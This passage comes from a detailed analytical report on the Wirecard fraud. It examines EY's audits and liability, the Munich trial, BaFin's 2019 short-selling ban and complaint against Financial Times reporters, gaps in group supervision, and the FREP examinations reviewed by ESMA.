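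The Wambach report has limits too. The team worked for one month, partly in EY's Berlin office on sealed laptops that did not allow downloads. It judged EY by what was in the audit files, following the profession's principle that undocumented work is treated as not done. Auditors may do more than they write down, so this can make an audit look worse than it was. Rödl & Partner also competes with EY for clients. The team did not rule on whether any audit as a whole was proper, and it conceded that other documents might have changed its findings.

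The inquiry committee's 4,500-page final report was harsher. It relied largely on Wambach's work and concluded that EY had seriously neglected essential audit procedures. Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany’s Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021) quoted Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat on the committee, as saying EY "could and should have noticed" the fraud. She was defending her party's finance minister, Olaf Scholz, whose ministry oversaw BaFin, so it suited her to blame the auditor. Her criticism is still fair for the trust accounts, because EY could have asked the bank for the balance, even though it could not have seen through every sham company.

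### How much the fees can explain

Like Enron, Wirecard paid its own auditor, and EY also did the 2008 special examination and Project Ring for it. Each job gave EY another reason to stay on good terms with its client. But dependence on fees explains less here than it did in Andersen's Houston office, where one client dominated the business.

Wirecard was fairly small for a DAX company. Wirecard's *Annual Report 2018* (2020) gives its revenue as €2.0 billion, a figure inflated by the false business, while Enron had claimed more than $100 billion. EY audited far larger German companies, and it lost several clients because of the scandal. The Financial Times (2023) reported that by April 2023 EY had lost Commerzbank, the asset manager DWS and the state development bank KfW, and had won no significant new audits since Wirecard's collapse. Keeping Wirecard was a bad deal for the firm as a whole.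 The partners in charge of the audit may have seen it differently, since their careers could depend on one client, but the evidence against them concerns what they accepted in the audit rather than their pay.

Habit probably mattered at least as much as who paid the auditor. Once EY had accepted the business in its memorandum, later teams could copy the description and ask for the same documents. An auditor who demands bank confirmations after several years without them also has to explain why she didn't need them before. That is harder to do when the company pays her, but a state-paid auditor would have faced the same problem.

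### Fines and lawsuits

APAS, whose English name is the Auditor Oversight Body (2023), decided on 31 March 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It imposed these penalties:

- a fine of €500,000 on the firm
- a two-year ban on taking new audit clients among public-interest entities, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers
- fines of €23,000 to €300,000 on five auditors

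Proceedings against another seven auditors ended without a decision because they had handed in their licences. Despite the ban, EY could still audit the large companies it already had as clients. The decision could be appealed, first to a joint panel within APAS and then through the courts up to the Federal Court of Justice.

The fine was small next to the damages investors sought. According to tagesschau's *Dämpfer für Zehntausende Wirecard-Kläger*, nearly 8,700 investors had sued by February 2025 and another 19,000 had registered claims without suing, for a total of up to €8.5 billion. EY was their main target because it was solvent. Braun had lost most of his fortune with Wirecard's shares, and the insolvency administrator's lawyers announced (SZA, 2025) that the Federal Court of Justice had ruled in the administrator's favour on how shareholders' claims rank in the insolvency.

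The investors hoped that one court would settle their common questions for everyone in a model case. In February 2025 the highest Bavarian court ruled that the claims against EY could not be part of that case. The law on model cases covered false information given to the capital market, and Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the accounts and EY's opinion. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* reported in October 2026 that the Federal Court of Justice had rejected every appeal against this ruling, from the model plaintiff and 1,076 others (case III ZB 7/25).

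The decision did not clear EY. Investors can still sue it individually for breaching its duties as an auditor. But *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), by the model plaintiff's lawyers at Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, acknowledges that, as the Federal Court pointed out, EY is liable to investors only if it intentionally caused harm in a way that offends public policy, so proving a careless audit will not be enough. APAS did not make proving intent any easier, since it reached no formal decision on whether EY had acted with intent or through negligence.

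The lawyers claim that the evidence against EY is overwhelming. They also say the decision will speed up the litigation, because Munich's courts can now resume the suits they had suspended, and they hope to finish in 2027. But the lawyers are a party to the dispute, and no court has yet found that EY meant to harm investors. People who only registered a claim have three months to file their own suit, at their own expense, or drop the claim.

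Wirecard's insolvency administrator acts in place of the company, EY's former client. In December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ordered EY to give him comprehensive information and access to its files, according to heise's *Wirecard scandal*. Those files could show what EY's staff thought of the trust accounts at the time.

### The trial in Munich

The criminal court is trying Markus Braun, Bellenhaus and von Erffa, but nobody from EY. Jan Marsalek, the board member responsible for the Asian business, fled in 2020. On 3 December 2026, dpa reported that the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after about four years of hearings, though further delays were possible. Prosecutors put the damage from the fraud at €3 billion. Bellenhaus has largely confirmed their account, while von Erffa denies taking part.

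Reports on the case give different figures for the missing cash. Wirecard put it at €1.9 billion in June 2020, and tagesschau and the broadcaster ZDF still use that figure. Recent dpa reports from the trial give €1.7 billion without explaining the difference. The insolvency administrator has found no sign that any of the money ever existed.

Braun blames Marsalek and insists that the Asian business was real and its profits were stolen. Födisch has dismissed this as speculation, and the judges have kept Braun in custody since 2020. Söller reports in *Wirecard-Prozess* that Braun's lawyer also argues Braun could have been deceived just as EY and BaFin were, since EY approved the accounts year after year and BaFin noticed nothing.

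## How BaFin treated Wirecard's critics

BaFin investigated possible market manipulation after public attacks on Wirecard in 2008 and 2016. In February 2019 it banned new bets against the company's shares, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against reporters from the Financial Times (FT). BaFin had some reason to be suspicious, since earlier critics had made money when the share price fell. But a critic's profit doesn't show whether the accusation is true, and BaFin made its doubts about the critics much more visible to investors than its doubts about Wirecard.

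### The warnings from 2008 to 2018

In 2008 the SdK, a German shareholder association, made serious accusations against Wirecard. But two of its managers had speculated against the company, and a court later sent them to prison. According to *Wirecard Newsletter 1* (2020) by Lothar Binding, then a member of parliament, the affair made Wirecard look like the victim of a smear campaign.

The FT began a series called House of Wirecard on its Alphaville blog in 2015. The reporters questioned how Wirecard accounted for its third-party partners and why it had agreed to pay €330 million for a group of Indian payment businesses whose key assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier. The auditors of Hermes, the most important of these businesses, had qualified their opinions because they could not verify key totals.

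In January 2018 the FT added that the Mauritius fund whose owners KPMG later failed to identify had bought Hermes for $37 million. Six weeks later the fund sold it to Wirecard in a $326 million package that also included a loss-making chain of currency exchange kiosks. The reporters suspected "round-tripping", in which a company sends money to an outsider who uses it to buy from the company, so that its own cash comes back looking like sales. These details come from the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), a review of the German supervisors by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator.

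In early 2016, Zatarra, a research firm with no previous publications, accused senior managers at Wirecard of laundering money and helping customers evade American limits on internet gambling. It also accused Wirecard's Asian business of deceiving Visa and Mastercard about its merchants. Most of Zatarra's information dated from 2006 to 2010, so even if the report was accurate, investors could have learned little from it about the current accounts.

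Raimund Röseler, a senior BaFin official, told the parliamentary inquiry that his colleagues had analysed the report, though he could not remember how they had obtained it (Bundestag, *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/36*, 2021). BaFin and public prosecutors also investigated whether somebody had used the report to manipulate Wirecard's share price. By February 2019 the prosecutors had applied to a court for a penalty order, which convicts the accused without a trial unless they object.

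Between 2016 and 2018, BaFin did not ask for an examination of Wirecard's accounts. ESMA later concluded that the press reports had given BaFin enough reason to request one. BaFin disagreed, because the private panel FREP had just examined the 2014 accounts and raised no objections.

### The Financial Times reports of 2019

The reports of 2019 rested on much better evidence, including Wirecard's own internal documents.

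| Date | What the FT reported | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January, 1 and 7 February | A senior executive in Singapore was under suspicion of using forged and backdated contracts; $37 million had moved in and out of Wirecard companies in suspicious transactions | A whistleblower's documents, including a preliminary report by the law firm Rajah & Tann |
| 29 March, 24 April and 20 May | Three partner firms supplied half of Wirecard's revenue and almost all of its profit | Whistleblowers, internal documents and visits to the partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines, which were tiny or did not exist |
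| 15 October | Of 34 customers listed for the partner Al Alam, eight had stopped trading before the supposed business took place and 15 had never heard of Al Alam | Wirecard's internal financial reports and inquiries with the customers |

Rajah & Tann's lawyers were working for Wirecard, so their findings were hard to dismiss as an invention by short sellers. They had found evidence of forged and backdated invoices and thought that serious crimes under Singapore's penal code might have taken place. The October report was also easy to test, because anyone with the list could call the 34 customers on it, and 23 of them would have raised doubts. In December the FT questioned whether Wirecard should have counted as cash €334 million in trust accounts linked to Al Alam.

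BaFin responded to the Singapore allegations on 15 February 2019 by asking FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. It gave the FT's reports as the reason, according to government answers that the member of parliament Fabio De Masi published. Three days after the request, BaFin banned new short positions, and investors learned of the ban at once. They didn't learn of the examination until the end of June 2020, after the insolvency.

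### Why BaFin suspected manipulation

BaFin thought the events of early 2019 resembled those of 2008 and 2016, when critics had attacked Wirecard, the share price had dropped and short sellers had profited. The press was again publishing damaging reports while short positions grew. Media reports also mentioned a statement that at least one short seller had known about the FT's articles in advance. Munich prosecutors also passed on a claim that Wirecard was being blackmailed, though BaFin did not include it in its published reasons for the short-selling ban.

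After the FT's articles, the prosecutors also opened an investigation into possible market manipulation, but they were not yet investigating Wirecard itself. In *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus*, Landgraf describes a "fatal" connection between the Munich prosecutors and BaFin. Each could take the other's suspicion as support for its own, although neither had shown that the articles were wrong.

Short selling before critical articles appeared could not show that Wirecard's critics were wrong. A short seller who has found a real fraud and one who has made up a story both sell first and hope that bad news will follow. Advance knowledge of an article may be evidence of illegal trading, but it does not show whether the article is accurate.

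The timing of the short selling was ambiguous too. BaFin saw a significant rise in short positions from 1 February and a sharper one from 7 February, but the FT had already published its first article on 30 January. Some traders may have known about the later articles in advance, while others may have read the first one and decided that the shares were overpriced.

### The ban of February 2019

BaFin relied on Article 20 of the EU's Short Selling Regulation. A national supervisor may restrict short selling under this article if:

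- adverse events seriously threaten financial stability or market confidence
- the restriction is necessary to deal with the threat
- the harm to the market's efficiency is not out of proportion to the benefits

BaFin imposed the ban through its *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019), which prohibited traders everywhere from opening or enlarging a net short position in Wirecard until 18 April. A net short position is the amount by which a trader's bets on a fall exceed her bets on a rise. For example, a trader who had sold 150 borrowed shares and owned another 100 had a net short position of 50 shares, which she could keep but not increase. Market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, were exempt.

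BaFin argued that market confidence was in danger. Wirecard's shares had fallen by 40% in just over two weeks, from €167 to €99, and BaFin feared a "downward spiral" that might spread uncertainty to other German shares. It also cited Wirecard's place in the DAX and its "importance for the economy". But it mentioned the accusations about Singapore only briefly and did not discuss whether the shares might be falling because the accusations were true.

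BaFin notified ESMA of the ban on Sunday 17 February, and ESMA, which had 24 hours to give an opinion, approved it the next day. *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019) considered the price drop, the short positions and the volatility a threat to market confidence, provided they did not result from "the release of fundamental information" about Wirecard. If the FT was right, that condition was not met and much of the case for the ban no longer held. ESMA conceded that the press reports might justify some selling, but it thought the timing and the events of 2008 and 2016 raised reasonable questions about a coordinated attack.

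ESMA's own figures also suggest that the worst of the panic may have passed. Implied volatility, which uses option prices to estimate the size of the price swings traders expect, rose from about 41% on 29 January to 100% on 8 February. By 14 February, four days before the ban, it had fallen to 81.5%.

An economist at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, also had doubts about a short-selling ban. In *Anmerkungen zu einem möglichen Leerverkaufsverbot für Wirecard-Aktien* (2019), a note dated 15 February, the economist warned that a large fall in a share price does not necessarily mean something is wrong with the market. Bans can make shares harder to trade and increase uncertainty, and the economist doubted that they support prices for long. Even if somebody was manipulating Wirecard's shares, the economist argued, it would be better to pursue the manipulators than to restrict everyone.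 The note does not show whether BaFin received it.

### Did the fear spread to other shares?

The central bank tested BaFin's fear of contagion in the Bundesbank's *Wie stark strahlt die Verunsicherung über Wirecard auf den gesamten Aktienmarkt aus* (2019), a study dated 27 February. Its economists used daily prices for 27 DAX shares from 2012 to 19 February 2019. They treated the market as one large portfolio and split up its variance, a measure of how much its value swings:

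σ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ σᵢⱼ

Here *w* is each share's weight in the portfolio and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of shares *i* and *j*, which measures how much they move together. If nervousness about Wirecard was spreading, Wirecard's covariances with other shares should have made up more of the total.

| | End of January 2019 | Mid-February 2019 | Late February 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirecard's annualised volatility | 44% | 147% | 82% |
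| Wirecard's weight in the portfolio | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Share of market variance from its covariances with other shares | 5.0% | 9.2% | Just under 2% |

The 147% annualised volatility of Wirecard's shares corresponds to a typical daily move of about 9%. The Bundesbank read the increase from 5.0% to 9.2% as a sign that some of the uncertainty had spread to other companies, and that more had spread than in 2016, when BaFin did not impose a ban.

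This may be weaker evidence of contagion than it seems, because a covariance also rises when one of the two shares becomes more volatile, even if they are no more closely linked. Wirecard's volatility had more than tripled, while its weight had fallen by about a third. These two changes alone would have raised the 5.0% to roughly 11%. The actual increase was smaller, so the shares need not have become more closely linked.

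Volatility in the whole market was about 15%, close to the average since 2012, and the Bundesbank found no general disruption. That weakens BaFin's argument for acting urgently, although its staff had to decide before they could see this study. The data end one day after the ban began, so they don't show whether the ban reduced the uncertainty about Wirecard.

### What the ban told investors

Wirecard's shares soared on news of the ban, according to the Oman Observer's *Germany bans speculative attacks on Wirecard stock*. The ban stopped short sellers from adding to their bets, but it probably also reassured other investors. BaFin had spoken publicly of "short attacks" on Wirecard but had not disclosed its request for an examination of the accounts, so a shareholder could reasonably conclude that the supervisor trusted the company. Shareholders who held on until June 2020 shared in the losses.

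Nobody knows how many people kept or bought Wirecard shares because the short-selling ban reassured them, since no price study separates that effect from the effect of having fewer short sellers. BaFin let the ban expire on 18 April 2019, but by then it had already gone to the prosecutors.

### The complaint against the journalists

On 9 April 2019 BaFin filed a criminal complaint in Munich over suspected market manipulation. The complaint targeted Financial Times reporters and several stock market traders, according to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag that cites the Süddeutsche Zeitung.

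BaFin received more information after the ban from informants and from supervisors in several EU countries, who passed on reports of suspicious trades from foreign investment firms, according to Fabio De Masi's summary of government answers. BaFin would not reveal when this information arrived or what it contained, because it had to protect its informants. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how strong the case against the traders was, though it may have been much stronger than the case against the reporters.

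Fabio De Masi asked the government how a journalist's "use of media access to deliver an opinion", a phrase from the complaint, could be a crime. The finance ministry replied that BaFin had taken the wording from Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (De Masi, 2019). Article 12 covers people who take a position in a share, comment on it in the media without disclosing their interest and then profit from the effect. This is a sensible rule against hidden conflicts of interest, but showing that a reporter broke it requires evidence about his trades or his links to traders, which a damaging article does not provide.

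Prosecutors eventually closed the investigation of the two journalists. One of them, Dan McCrum, told the Committee to Protect Journalists that he received an official notice but no acknowledgement from BaFin that the reporting had been accurate. He had found it "baffling" that the regulator read the evidence the FT kept publishing so differently. He had not taken the risk of prosecution very seriously, but the affair turned a question about Wirecard's accounts into a contest between the company's reputation and the newspaper's.

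BaFin did not file a criminal complaint against Wirecard until 2 June 2020, nearly 14 months after its complaint against the reporters. It accused the company of misleading investors about the interim results of KPMG's special investigation. The prosecutors searched Wirecard's offices three days later.

### Share dealing, the finance ministry and support abroad

ESMA's November 2020 review raised doubts about BaFin's independence, but no evidence has shown that a lack of independence explains how BaFin treated the critics. The review covered the supervision of company accounts, not the ban on short selling, which ESMA itself had approved.

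Some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and mid-2020. BaFin said they were a "very small" proportion of the staff with access to inside information and that none had been directly responsible for supervising Wirecard. A superior had reviewed each trade. But BaFin did not track which shares its employees owned after it hired them, and it argued that the law did not allow it to. It therefore couldn't rule out that people who handled warnings about Wirecard would lose money if the warnings proved true. FREP had a stricter rule that required everyone who worked on an examination to declare that they held no shares in the company.

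Gulf Times reported that the finance ministry planned to ban BaFin's staff from trading in the companies they supervised. ESMA called the existing weaknesses severe.

ESMA was also concerned that the finance ministry could influence BaFin. BaFin sent the ministry at least 17 reports about Wirecard, three in 2016 and 14 in 2019 and 2020, some of them before BaFin acted. BaFin admitted that this much reporting was unprecedented. Its executive board members also held eight-year contracts with the ministry, renewable only if both sides agreed. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry had tried to influence BaFin's decisions, but it had no full record of their telephone calls, so it could conclude only that there was a heightened risk of influence.

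One document suggests that the government did not always protect Wirecard. In May 2020 a government representative wrote to BaFin promising to support every measure needed to clear up the matter. But KPMG had already reported that it could not verify Wirecard's revenue.

The government also promoted Wirecard abroad. The Daily Herald reported that Chancellor Angela Merkel faced questions about lobbying for the company on a 2019 visit to China. She told the parliamentary inquiry that Wirecard had received no special treatment. Even if that is true, her support may have made the company look more trustworthy. It doesn't prove that anyone told BaFin to go after Wirecard's critics.

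A shared belief in Wirecard may explain more of BaFin's conduct than pressure from ministers does. FREP recalled that many people considered the company a flagship of German financial technology, and BaFin cited its economic importance when it imposed the ban. Even without instruction from a minister, officials who see a company this way can mistake an attack on it for an attack on the German market.

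### BaFin's defence, and what it could have done instead

BaFin made some good points in its reply to ESMA. The law required BaFin to report facts that pointed to a crime, and it argued that newspaper articles alone were not enough for a formal complaint against Wirecard. It still told the prosecutors about the FT's articles of January, February and October 2019. It also noted that other journalists and analysts had praised Wirecard at the time, and that even KPMG had been unable to establish the facts by April 2020. ESMA's reviewers knew the outcome when they assessed BaFin, although they tried to disregard it.

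This is a better reason for BaFin's caution towards Wirecard than for the short-selling ban. BaFin did not have to restrict short selling, and it did so before anyone had established whether the price drop was justified. It could have continued to investigate suspicious trades without telling the market that Wirecard was under attack.

A supervisor can check a critic's claims without first deciding whether he is honest. If a short seller produces a contract, an investigator can ask the other party whether it signed. The short seller's profit has no bearing on whether the contract is genuine. If he also traded illegally, prosecutors can charge him even if his accusation was correct. But those investigating the company and those investigating the short seller need to share information. ESMA found that BaFin's accounting team had been unaware of some press reports about Wirecard, including some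 that preceded a sharp drop in the share price.

Deciding what to make public is harder. A supervisor that announces an examination after every accusation gives dishonest short sellers an easy way to push down a share price. Keeping all examinations secret avoids this but leaves investors without a warning. BaFin did worse than either by publicising its action against short sellers while keeping its examination of Wirecard's accounts confidential. It could at least have said that the short-selling ban did not mean it had judged whether the reports were true.

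Checking the claims might have been slow. On 29 June 2020, four days after Wirecard's insolvency, BaFin's counterpart in Singapore reported that its investigation was still running. BaFin also could not simply send its accountants to Wirecard's headquarters in February 2019, because German law had FREP examine the accounts first.

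## Gaps between supervisors: Wirecard's classification and the two-tier system

BaFin supervised Wirecard Bank, but not the listed parent company, Wirecard AG, as part of a banking group. For the parent's accounts, it had to rely on FREP, a private panel that examined them first and only if the company agreed. Critics in parliament concentrated on the gap in banking supervision, but the reliance on FREP probably mattered more, because banking supervision of the whole group would not have required anyone to check the trust accounts in Asia.

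### The test for a financial holding company

Under EU law, a bank's supervisor also oversees the bank's parent if that parent is a financial holding company. To qualify as one, the parent must have subsidiaries that are "exclusively or mainly" banks, investment firms or other financial institutions, and at least one must be a bank or an investment firm. Enria (2020), then head of banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB), explained this test in a letter to a German member of parliament.

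Wirecard AG owned a bank, so its classification depended on whether its subsidiaries were "mainly" financial. In 2014 the European Banking Authority advised supervisors to check whether financial subsidiaries made up more than 50% of the group's equity, consolidated assets, revenues or staff, or of another indicator they thought relevant. The advice became binding only when the EU wrote it into law in 2019.

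BaFin and the Bundesbank applied the test in 2017. The German federal government (Bundesregierung) described their review in *Zur Einstufung der Wirecard AG als Technologieunternehmen und zur Verbindung zum Zahlungsdiensteaufsichtsgesetz* (2020), an answer to questions from opposition members. The Bundesbank listed the 41 companies in the group at the end of 2015, using figures from Wirecard Bank. The financial subsidiaries accounted for well under 50% of the group's equity, revenue and staff, but more than 50% of its assets.

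The two authorities set the asset figure aside because it included debts between the group's own companies, which the European guidance required to be excluded. They never asked for a corrected figure. They also argued that assets say little about a business that earns its money by handling transactions. This is reasonable, since a bank holds large sums for its customers however little it earns. But one of the four indicators exceeded the threshold, and asking for the missing figures would have taken very little effort.

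The fraud may have affected the classification. Suppose a group's financial subsidiaries report €30 million in revenue and its other companies report €70 million, which makes the financial share 30%. If €50 million of the other companies' revenue is invented, the true share is 60% (30 ÷ 50). Wirecard booked its third-party revenue through subsidiaries in Dubai, Dublin and Aschheim, and the outcome of the review suggests that BaFin did not count these as financial institutions. Wirecard's true shares for 2015 are unknown, but false revenue in those subsidiaries would have made the group's financial share look smaller than it was.

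The supervisors had decided only that Wirecard AG was not a financial holding company. Calling it a "technology company" was convenient, but banking law has no such category.

### Who decided, and when they looked again

Wirecard AG owned its bank through another company, Wirecard Acquiring & Issuing. BaFin and the Bundesbank did class this company as a financial holding company in 2017, because it owned only financial institutions: the bank, a British card company and a small Turkish e-money firm. They saw little benefit in supervising the three together. Wirecard responded by planning to move the bank directly under the parent, which would have ended the middle company's status without changing the parent's.

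The plan needed approval from the ECB, which gave its decision in January 2019. This later led to a dispute over who had classified Wirecard AG. BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, told German lawmakers that BaFin had made every decision in consensus with the Bundesbank and the ECB (BloombergQuint's *ECB Says It Had No Role in Key Decision on Wirecard Oversight*). Three people at the closed meeting understood him to say that the ECB was behind the decision, but his spokeswoman denied that he had blamed it (Zawya's *German watchdog worked with ECB, Bundesbank on Wirecard decisions*).

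In an earlier letter, to a member of the European Parliament, Enria (2020) wrote that the ECB had played no role in the assessment, which was BaFin's sole responsibility. The ECB's decision of January 2019 merely cited BaFin's classification as one of its facts. The German government nevertheless presents the classification as consistent with the review that led to that decision. If Enria is right, the ECB's decision does not independently support BaFin's view.

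Wirecard never carried out the reorganisation. Reuters' *Germany missed chances to put Wirecard on watchlist* reports, citing one person with direct knowledge, that officials spent months in the second half of 2019 discussing whether to put the company on a watchlist, with the ECB taking part, but took no action. By then Wirecard's reported assets had doubled, from €2.9 billion in 2015 to €5.9 billion in 2018. The conditions for a new formal review were not in place until June 2020, the month of the insolvency.

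### One company under five sets of rules

Other authorities had to classify Wirecard AG too, each for its own purpose.

| Rules | Who decided | View of Wirecard AG |
|---|---|---|
| Banking groups | BaFin, with the Bundesbank | Not a financial holding company |
| Payment services | BaFin | Provided none itself |
| Payment systems | ECB and national central banks | Neither a payment system nor a payment scheme |
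| Collateral for central bank loans | ECB and national central banks | A holding company, so its unsecured bonds did not qualify |
| Money laundering | Bavaria | Disputed until after the insolvency |

The collateral decision differed from the others. The Bundesbank's *Wirecard*, a slide with speaker's notes that the parliamentary inquiry obtained, describes it. The Bundesbank staff who handled collateral used the same legal definition as the banking supervisors, but they saw a "strong indication" that Wirecard AG was a holding company. A committee of central bankers agreed unanimously. The staff relied mainly on the company's ownership of a bank and did not apply the 50% test, and the notes warn against drawing conclusions about Wirecard's status in banking supervision. The decision protected the central banks from Wirecard's bonds but did not protect investors in its shares.

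The dispute over money laundering supervision lasted longest. German law requires certain businesses to check their customers and report suspicious payments. BaFin enforces these duties at banks, but the states enforce them at "financial companies", which the law defines separately. If Wirecard AG was one, the district government of Lower Bavaria had to supervise it.

Lower Bavaria first contacted BaFin about this on 25 February 2020, after an adviser to Wirecard had told the Lower Bavarian authority that the company considered itself a financial company. Lower Bavaria agreed and asked BaFin for a final opinion, but BaFin replied that it had no authority to give one. In May Lower Bavaria repeated that it thought it was responsible. On 25 June, the day Wirecard filed for insolvency, Bavaria's interior ministry called the question open but leaned towards the view that Lower Bavaria was not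 responsible. In July the state's interior minister denied that it was.

The federal official Marcus Pleyer later told the inquiry that he found it "very plausible" that Wirecard AG had been a financial company, but he would not give a binding opinion either (Bundestag, *Endgültiges Protokoll (Bandabschrift) 19/39 II*, 2021). So for at least four months no authority accepted responsibility for a company that had more or less volunteered for supervision. A money-laundering supervisor would have checked how Wirecard AG vetted its customers. It might also have asked who the merchants in Asia were, a dangerous question for Wirecard, but it had no duty to check the accounts.

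### What group-wide supervision would have added

German lawmakers argued that classing Wirecard AG as a financial holding company would have allowed much stricter control of its accounting. The federal government disagreed. BaFin would have checked whether the group had enough capital and cash, but it would have started from the accounts that EY had approved and would not have examined them without a specific reason. It would also have supervised only the banks, the financial institutions and some companies that provided services to them.

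The government's argument is fairly strong, although it was defending its own supervisor. If the companies in Dubai, Dublin and Aschheim did not count as financial institutions, they could have stayed outside the supervised group, along with the trust accounts. Had BaFin counted them, it would at least have had to ask whether cash held by a trustee in Singapore was available to pay the group's debts. That might have led BaFin to the bank, but only if it had refused to accept the trustee's letter, which EY accepted.

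BaFin had some access to the parent, Wirecard AG. Section 44b of the German Banking Act lets it request information from anyone who owns a large stake in a bank, and order an audit of the owner if there are signs that they are unfit. During its review of the reorganisation, BaFin never asked Wirecard AG for information and relied on what it already had and what Wirecard Bank told it. After the press reports, it also regularly questioned the bank about the allegations against its parent, although the bank said it had no part in the third-party business.

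The government says that BaFin knew of no possible crimes by Wirecard's managers, and that a simple suspicion would not have justified an audit. This explanation is convincing for the review that ended in January 2019, but much less so for the months that followed, because in February BaFin considered the Financial Times' articles on forged contracts specific enough to ask FREP for an examination.

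### How the two tiers worked

Germany's system for checking listed companies' accounts began in 2005 and ended in 2021. An examination went through these steps:

1. FREP chose a company by rotation, at random or because of a suspected error. BaFin could also request an examination if it had specific signs of a serious one.
2. FREP asked the company whether it would take part, which was voluntary.
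3. FREP sent written questions, and the company answered them.
4. If FREP found an error and the company accepted it, BaFin made the company publish the error.
5. BaFin examined the accounts itself if the company refused to take part, rejected FREP's result, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work. It could also take over when it was already examining the same matter at a bank, insurer or investment company.

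FREP considered the voluntary first step a strength because it believed companies would discuss mistakes more openly with fellow professionals than with a public authority. Its record gives this view some support. ESMA reports that in 1,537 examinations over 15 years, companies refused to take part 33 times and rejected the result 68 times, so BaFin had to step in for one of these reasons in only about 7% of cases.

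A company that is lying, though, does best to agree to everything and answer slowly, because as long as it cooperates, the examination stays with people who can't compel it to produce anything.

FREP was also small. In July 2020 it had 15 examiners and one legal adviser to cover 548 companies, with an annual budget of about €6.2 million. Each examiner worked on six or seven cases at once. FREP's budget for special examinations had fallen from €700,000 to €400,000 a year, partly because it never spent the full amount. BaFin had six people reviewing accounts and needed its administrative council's consent to move staff from other departments to help them.

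### The examination that found nothing

FREP had already examined Wirecard once. In December 2014 it picked the company's 2014 accounts by rotation. The examination took 19.5 months, compared with an average of eight, and ended in December 2016 with no error found.

FREP began with topics that ESMA considered minor and left out Wirecard's receivables from customers and partners. In September 2016 a whistleblower wrote to FREP about these receivables. Across the group, the amounts Wirecard was owed in its acquiring business nearly equalled the amounts it owed, but subsidiaries such as those in Dubai and Ireland didn't seem to show the matching debts. The whistleblower offered to talk, but FREP believed that its duty of confidentiality prevented a conversation, which ESMA found hard to understand.

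ESMA's reviewers said FREP should have asked Wirecard at that point which subsidiaries held the receivables, who and where the partners were, and how much each owed. Those questions would have led FREP to the third-party business more than two years before the Financial Times described it in 2019. FREP told ESMA that it had looked into the supposed mismatch and found the accounting clear, but its files had only a couple of sentences on the allegations. FREP had already closed the case when a German magazine repeated the allegations in 2017 and BaFin inquired about them. It then asked for a breakdown by subsidiary, and told BaFin that nothing suggested an error.

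FREP did not examine Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017. It normally examined companies in the main share indices every four or five years, so a clean result delayed Wirecard's next examination, much as a finished SEC review had delayed Enron's. New signs of risk could prompt an earlier examination. FREP looked for these mostly in German newspapers, company announcements and Google alerts, and ESMA concluded that it had missed the warnings in the international press. BaFin relied largely on FREP's monitoring.

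Even a company that FREP considered risky could avoid examination. Unless there was concrete evidence of an error, FREP put the company in a pool and selected 40% of the pool at random for examination each year. If Wirecard had been in the pool for all three years and each draw was independent, it would have had a 22% chance of never being selected (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

### Three sets of questions in sixteen months

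BaFin first responded to the Financial Times' 2019 articles by opening a market manipulation investigation on 1 February. On 11 February, FREP selected Wirecard's 2018 annual accounts for a full examination. Four days later, BaFin requested a narrower one, limited to the Singapore allegations and the accounts for the first half of 2018, which no auditor had checked. BaFin's requests took priority, so the full examination had to wait.

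| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2019 | FREP asks Wirecard to take part; Wirecard agrees on 27 February |
| 1 April | First set of questions; Wirecard finishes answering on 11 June |
| 18 June | Second set; Wirecard answers late, on 12 July |
| July | FREP changes its examination team |
| Late October | FREP adds the third-party business, the trust accounts and the Indian purchase, then decides to wait for KPMG |
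| 17 December | FREP asks for KPMG's letter of engagement and receives it five weeks later |
| 28 April 2020 | KPMG's report appears |
| 14 May | FREP tells BaFin that it plans to send Wirecard a provisional finding of error in July; BaFin has no substantial doubts about its work |
| 22 May | Third set of questions |
| 17 June | BaFin passes on EY's warning about false bank confirmations |
| 26 June | FREP tells Wirecard, by now insolvent, that it has found errors |

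FREP let eleven months pass between its second and third sets of questions. Waiting for KPMG was understandable, since KPMG had far more people on the case and FREP did not want to repeat its work. But KPMG worked for Wirecard, and FREP could have continued with its own questions. Maijoor (2020), the chair of ESMA, presented its review to the European Parliament in *Introductory statement*. He said that FREP also missed possible sources of information because it did not ask in time to speak to EY, KPMG or Wirecard's supervisory board.

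BaFin, the public authority, took over the case only on 24 July 2020. Wirecard, by then insolvent, had written that it could not comment on the findings because of its situation. FREP treated this as disagreement, which is why the case passed to BaFin.

### ESMA's review

On the day of Wirecard's insolvency, the European Commission asked ESMA to investigate. ESMA's *Questions and Answers Fast Track Peer Review on the Wirecard case* (2020) explains that ESMA has no direct power over companies' accounts. The law also did not let it open a formal investigation into a breach of the accounting rules, so it set up a committee of its own staff and experts from other national supervisors to assess BaFin and FREP against ESMA's guidelines. The review covered January 2015 to 25 August 2020 and left out auditing, market abuse, short selling and Wirecard's governance.

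The committee worked fast, held its visits by video, and could read some of BaFin's files only on a shared screen. Germany's overseer of auditors would not discuss Wirecard, citing confidentiality.

ESMA graded the two bodies on a four-step scale. "Partially" is the second-lowest grade and means that severe deficiencies left some material risks unaddressed.

| Expectation met | FREP, 2015–2018 | FREP, 2019–2020 | BaFin, 2015–2018 | BaFin, 2019–2020 |
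|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and experience | Fully | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Choosing accounts to examine | Partially | Fully | Largely | Fully |
| Examining them | Partially | Largely | Not applicable | Largely |

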